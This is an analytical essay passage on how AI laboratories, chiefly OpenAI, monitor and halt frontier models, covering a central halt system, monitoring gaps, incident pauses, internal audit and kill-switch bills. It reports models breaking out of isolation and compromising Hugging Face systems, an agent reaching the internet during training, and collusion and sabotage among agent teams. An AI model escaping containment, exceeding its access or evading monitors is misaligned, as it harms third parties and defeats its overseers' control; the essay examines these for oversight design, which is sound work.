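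OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026, rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. OpenAI has to record why it considers the risk acceptable, and recommendations from its internal Safety Advisory Group inform that judgement. The group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The independent authority proposed after the Columbia space shuttle accident would have had more power than the advisory group, because a shuttle that did not meet a standard could not have flown without the authority's permission.

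The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally. The stage reviews therefore matter most for research and internal work.

### A central halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks a research organization's jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It does this through the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function. An organization may have thousands of jobs running, each started by a different team with its own software. If stopping a job depended on that software, someone would have to find the right team, which might not have built a working switch.

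Software can also pause a training job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training and can raise an alert or pause the job, depending on how serious the problem looks. Dietterich wanted AI systems to have the power to halt human operations. That power is easier to justify over a training job, because a false alarm usually wastes only research time.

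If the central system fails or someone tampers with it, the models stop producing output until it is working again. This makes research more tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, since one breakdown can stop every frontier research job at once. For most experiments, an unnecessary interruption does much less harm than an agent that nobody can stop, but the same design would be a poor choice for an agent that forwards reports of gas leaks.

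Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on the number of agents. At one action every ten seconds, the rate used earlier for the insurer's agents, a single agent takes three or four more actions before the halt, and a team of 10,000 takes about 35,000. Stopping the output also does not undo what the agents have already done, and a program they have started elsewhere may keep running. A large team therefore needs strict limits on which systems it can access, even if it can be halted quickly.

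The *Frontier Governance Framework* makes response teams responsible for containing incidents and lists employee reports as one way to discover them, but it does not name anyone who may order a halt.

### Who noticed, and who acted

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. 日本時事新聞 reports that an internal service broke down on 4 July and that OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

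OpenAI then improved its monitoring, and the improvement was evident on 20 September, when an agent in training reached the internet without permission. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got online, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

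About 162 minutes passed between the agent's first success and the end of the run. Someone at OpenAI acknowledged the problem with 147 of those minutes, or roughly 90%, still to go. An agent taking one action every ten seconds could take almost 900 actions in those 147 minutes. Faster detection could have saved at most about 12 minutes.

Part of the delay came from uncertainty about what to do. *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (罗, 2026), an article in a Beijing newspaper, reported that the team was confused for a time over whether to pause. The aircraft carriers' rule that anyone may halt flying avoids this kind of confusion.

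The Control Room removes only some of the delay in stopping a job. Staff can use a central switch instead of searching for the right one, and the monitoring software can now pause a job without waiting for anyone. But the 35 seconds it takes to stop a job are counted from when somebody decides to intervene. If the software only raises an alert and the staff discuss it for two hours, the job can run for two hours and 35 seconds. OpenAI could remove most of that delay by letting whoever acknowledges an alert halt the job before any discussion.

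罗 reports that the monitoring also had not correctly flagged earlier attempts to reach outside services, and that one monitoring system had excluded the training environment. Central monitoring that leaves out some environments has the same weakness as a register that leaves out some agents.

Other incidents came to light much later. By mid-September OpenAI had found about 24 cases of bad behaviour by its agents and notified dozens of outside parties, and it expected the full review to take months. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had told the government only in September about an agent that had entered a system connected with public health insurance in June. The operators of a system that an agent has entered cannot protect it, or warn the people whose data it holds, until they know what happened.

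### Pauses and a delayed release

OpenAI's leaders have also stopped work on a much larger scale. In August the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's highest category of hacking ability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that OpenAI moved resources towards safety.

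A second pause followed the September incident. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it investigated the cause and added barriers in two independent layers. It decided not to resume training the model involved. As with the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, the pause began before the investigation was complete, and ending it depended on specific corrections.

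In the same weeks, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against the risk of unauthorized behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

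These decisions show that OpenAI is willing to accept delays for safety, at least after a serious incident. They are weaker evidence of what it does in ordinary weeks, when a research team wants to continue and nothing has gone wrong yet. NASA also grounded the shuttle after each disaster, but managers under schedule pressure cut back safety work in the years between.

### Where the laboratories fit among the four positions

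OpenAI's written policies are closest to the position that favours a strong central safety authority. The table applies the six decision rights to OpenAI's own use of frontier models.

| Right | Arrangement at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Approve | A safety review before each wider use, subject to oversight by a board committee |
| Set limits | Shared infrastructure that isolates models during research |
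| Watch | Monitoring of all frontier models in research and internal use |
| Stop | A central system, which monitoring software can also use |
| Investigate | Response teams under a company-wide incident plan |
| Answer for harm | Separate legal entities for California's law and the EU's code of practice |

Much of this fits Leveson's account, since common limits apply to every team and a central system receives information from all of them. Employees also have one right that resembles those on the flight deck. Anyone at OpenAI, including a junior researcher, may propose that the company disclose an incident, and if people disagree about publishing it, the Safety Advisory Group decides. However, this right applies to disclosure after an incident and gives employees no control over an agent while it is running.

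Senior management can scale back this arrangement, which is the usual weakness of central authority. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Teams may also resist monitoring because it uses computing power. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing the company needs. A team with a fixed supply of computers would therefore complete about 17% less work. If each team could choose, some would probably switch the monitoring off for experiments they considered harmless. A central requirement removes that choice, but teams still have a reason to push for exceptions.

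Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents worked with a shared database and what Martin calls layered safety controls. These controls fit any of the four positions because they limit what agents can do, no matter who in the company has the authority to stop them.

Anthropic's experiments give some support to Perrow's followers. The company's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in groups of Claude agents. Quirks that are harmless in one agent can combine to make the whole group fail, and agents do worst when they have to treat each other as lasting colleagues with no clear hierarchy. The article also observes that existing institutions assume human-speed oversight is enough. A team of thousands of agents therefore belongs in the complex, tightly coupled corner of Perrow's grid unless its designers divide it into parts.

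The September incident is less clearly a normal accident. The monitoring gap, the failed automatic stop and the confused response were separate faults, and someone could have found each beforehand. Perrow would probably have called the incident a preventable failure of components and management.

### Should laboratories copy high-reliability organizations?

Some people concerned about AI risk have proposed that laboratories adopt the practices of aircraft carriers and air traffic control before their models become more dangerous. This may take too long. A group of five hospitals in Iowa needed eight or nine years of changes in management and culture to reduce its serious safety events to zero, by its own count. A laboratory that started such a programme today would be overseeing very different models by the time it finished. The hospitals' count is also uncertain because it depends on what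 they treated as a departure from standard care, and a hospital can almost eliminate a few errors that are easy to count while still making many others.

Feedback is also harder to get in research. On an aircraft carrier or in an operating theatre, people usually notice a serious mistake soon and can compare the next attempt with the last. Research is less repetitive, and its failures can stay hidden. In September, OpenAI was still going through old records to find out what its agents had done months before.

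OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges a similar limit. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an operation is safe enough. OpenAI thinks laboratories should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear engineers do not face in the same way.

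Models may also behave differently during tests. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that a passed test is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for most machines. An aircraft carrier's arresting gear, for example, may break, but it does not work differently when it is being inspected. Navaie wants claims about AI safety to meet standards of evidence closer to those of aviation and nuclear power. In a pilot study of ten AI safety papers, he found none whose main claim had been checked independently. The sample was small enough that the true share of papers with independently checked claims could be as high as 28%, and he classified the papers alone.

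Copying the wrong practices could make a laboratory less safe. Suppose it requires a long checklist before every experiment, but most of the items are unrelated to that experiment's risks. Researchers start to skip items, nothing goes wrong, and soon they routinely skip even the few that matter. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in her study of the Challenger disaster. A checklist works best where people already know which omissions cause accidents, as in much of aviation.

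Deferring to experts is awkward too. The researcher who trained a model may know more about it than anyone else but have little experience of security. She may also be the one who most wants the experiment to continue. A security engineer may recognize an intrusion at once without understanding why the model attempted it. A laboratory would need to decide in advance which of them can stop the job, and it is safer to let either of them do so.

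Some practices should transfer more easily because they don't require a theory of how models fail. Airlines put more people in the cockpit than a quiet flight needs, so that someone is available when work suddenly increases or a colleague makes a mistake. A laboratory could have a second person on call who has no stake in the experiment. It could also train junior researchers to contradict senior ones and protect staff who report their own errors.

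AI laboratories have one advantage over aircraft carriers because they can rehearse many failures cheaply, whereas a navy cannot crash aircraft for practice. OpenAI has its strongest models work in groups to try to break out of its research environment, so that staff can find weaknesses first. These rehearsals cover only the kinds of escape that those models attempt, and a later model may find others.

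### The case for internal audit

An internal auditor, the third line in the three-lines model, would check whether the research teams and the safety staff do what the company believes they do, but would not decide whether an experiment is worth the risk. At OpenAI, the auditor's reports would naturally go to the board's safety and security committee, which otherwise has to rely largely on information from the people whose work it oversees.

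The September incident is a good argument for such a function. By running a harmless job that broke a rule, an auditor could have discovered that an automatic stop did not work or that a monitoring system ignored one training environment, without needing to understand the agent's reasoning. The safety staff could run the same test, but they would be checking their own work, and they are usually busy with the next model.

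A single successful test would prove little, because a stop that works only 90% of the time would still pass it 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that the stop works more than 90% of the time, the auditor needs 29 successes in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. To be equally confident that it works more than 99% of the time, the auditor needs 299. These figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real incidents. Software could run 299 tests of the central halt in a few days and repeat them after each important change.

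Testing people is harder. An auditor could send a realistic alert at three in the morning without warning and measure how long the person on duty takes to halt the job. If she calls her manager first, the company learns that she has the authority to halt it in policy but not in practice. Frequent drills would annoy staff and waste some computing time, and people might assume that real alerts were drills too. A few each year, in different teams, would probably be enough to show whether staff know they can halt a job without asking first.

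Audits have limits that matter especially at an AI laboratory. Good auditors would need to understand the technology, and the research teams want to hire the same people. An audit of last year's safeguards may also have little bearing on this year's models. And an audit that checks only compliance doesn't show whether the rules are good. If OpenAI had never required the training run to stop automatically, such an audit would have found nothing wrong.

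### Assessors and lawmakers

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols for these assessments cover disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, had already produced separate reports on the Hugging Face incident.

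Perrow wanted outsiders to take a larger part in investigations. Outsiders working on site can discover things that a published report leaves out, but they depend on the company for access. They may also come to share the assumptions of the teams they work with, so Thompson's tension between independence and knowledge applies to them too. Assessors from several organizations are less likely to share all of those assumptions.

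So far, laws have changed what developers write down more than how they divide authority. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland is responsible for compliance with the EU code. OpenAI Ireland's board oversees these risks for EU purposes. OpenAI must reassess the framework at least once a year and publish significant changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

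Requiring a company to document its processes and follow them gives regulators a named company to question and a written standard to compare with its conduct. A laboratory could meet these requirements with a powerful safety office or with research teams that control their own experiments. A framework written for regulators can therefore be complete without specifying whether a researcher may halt her own experiment.

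Some American politicians want to settle who controls the kill switch for AI systems. According to Stan, two members of the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after the Hugging Face incident. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave that control with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September 2026. That month, California's governor ordered state officials to work towards a kill switch for frontier models and to check regularly that it works.

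A government off switch would be useful if a laboratory refused to stop a dangerous system, because no internal rule can prevent such a refusal. It would be slow against an agent that is already loose. On 20 September an OpenAI employee saw the alert within about 15 minutes, and calling Washington would have added another person to a decision that was already taking too long. Experts also note that a large model may run in data centres around the world, some of them outside the developer's control. A shutdown order would then have to reach every company running a copy.
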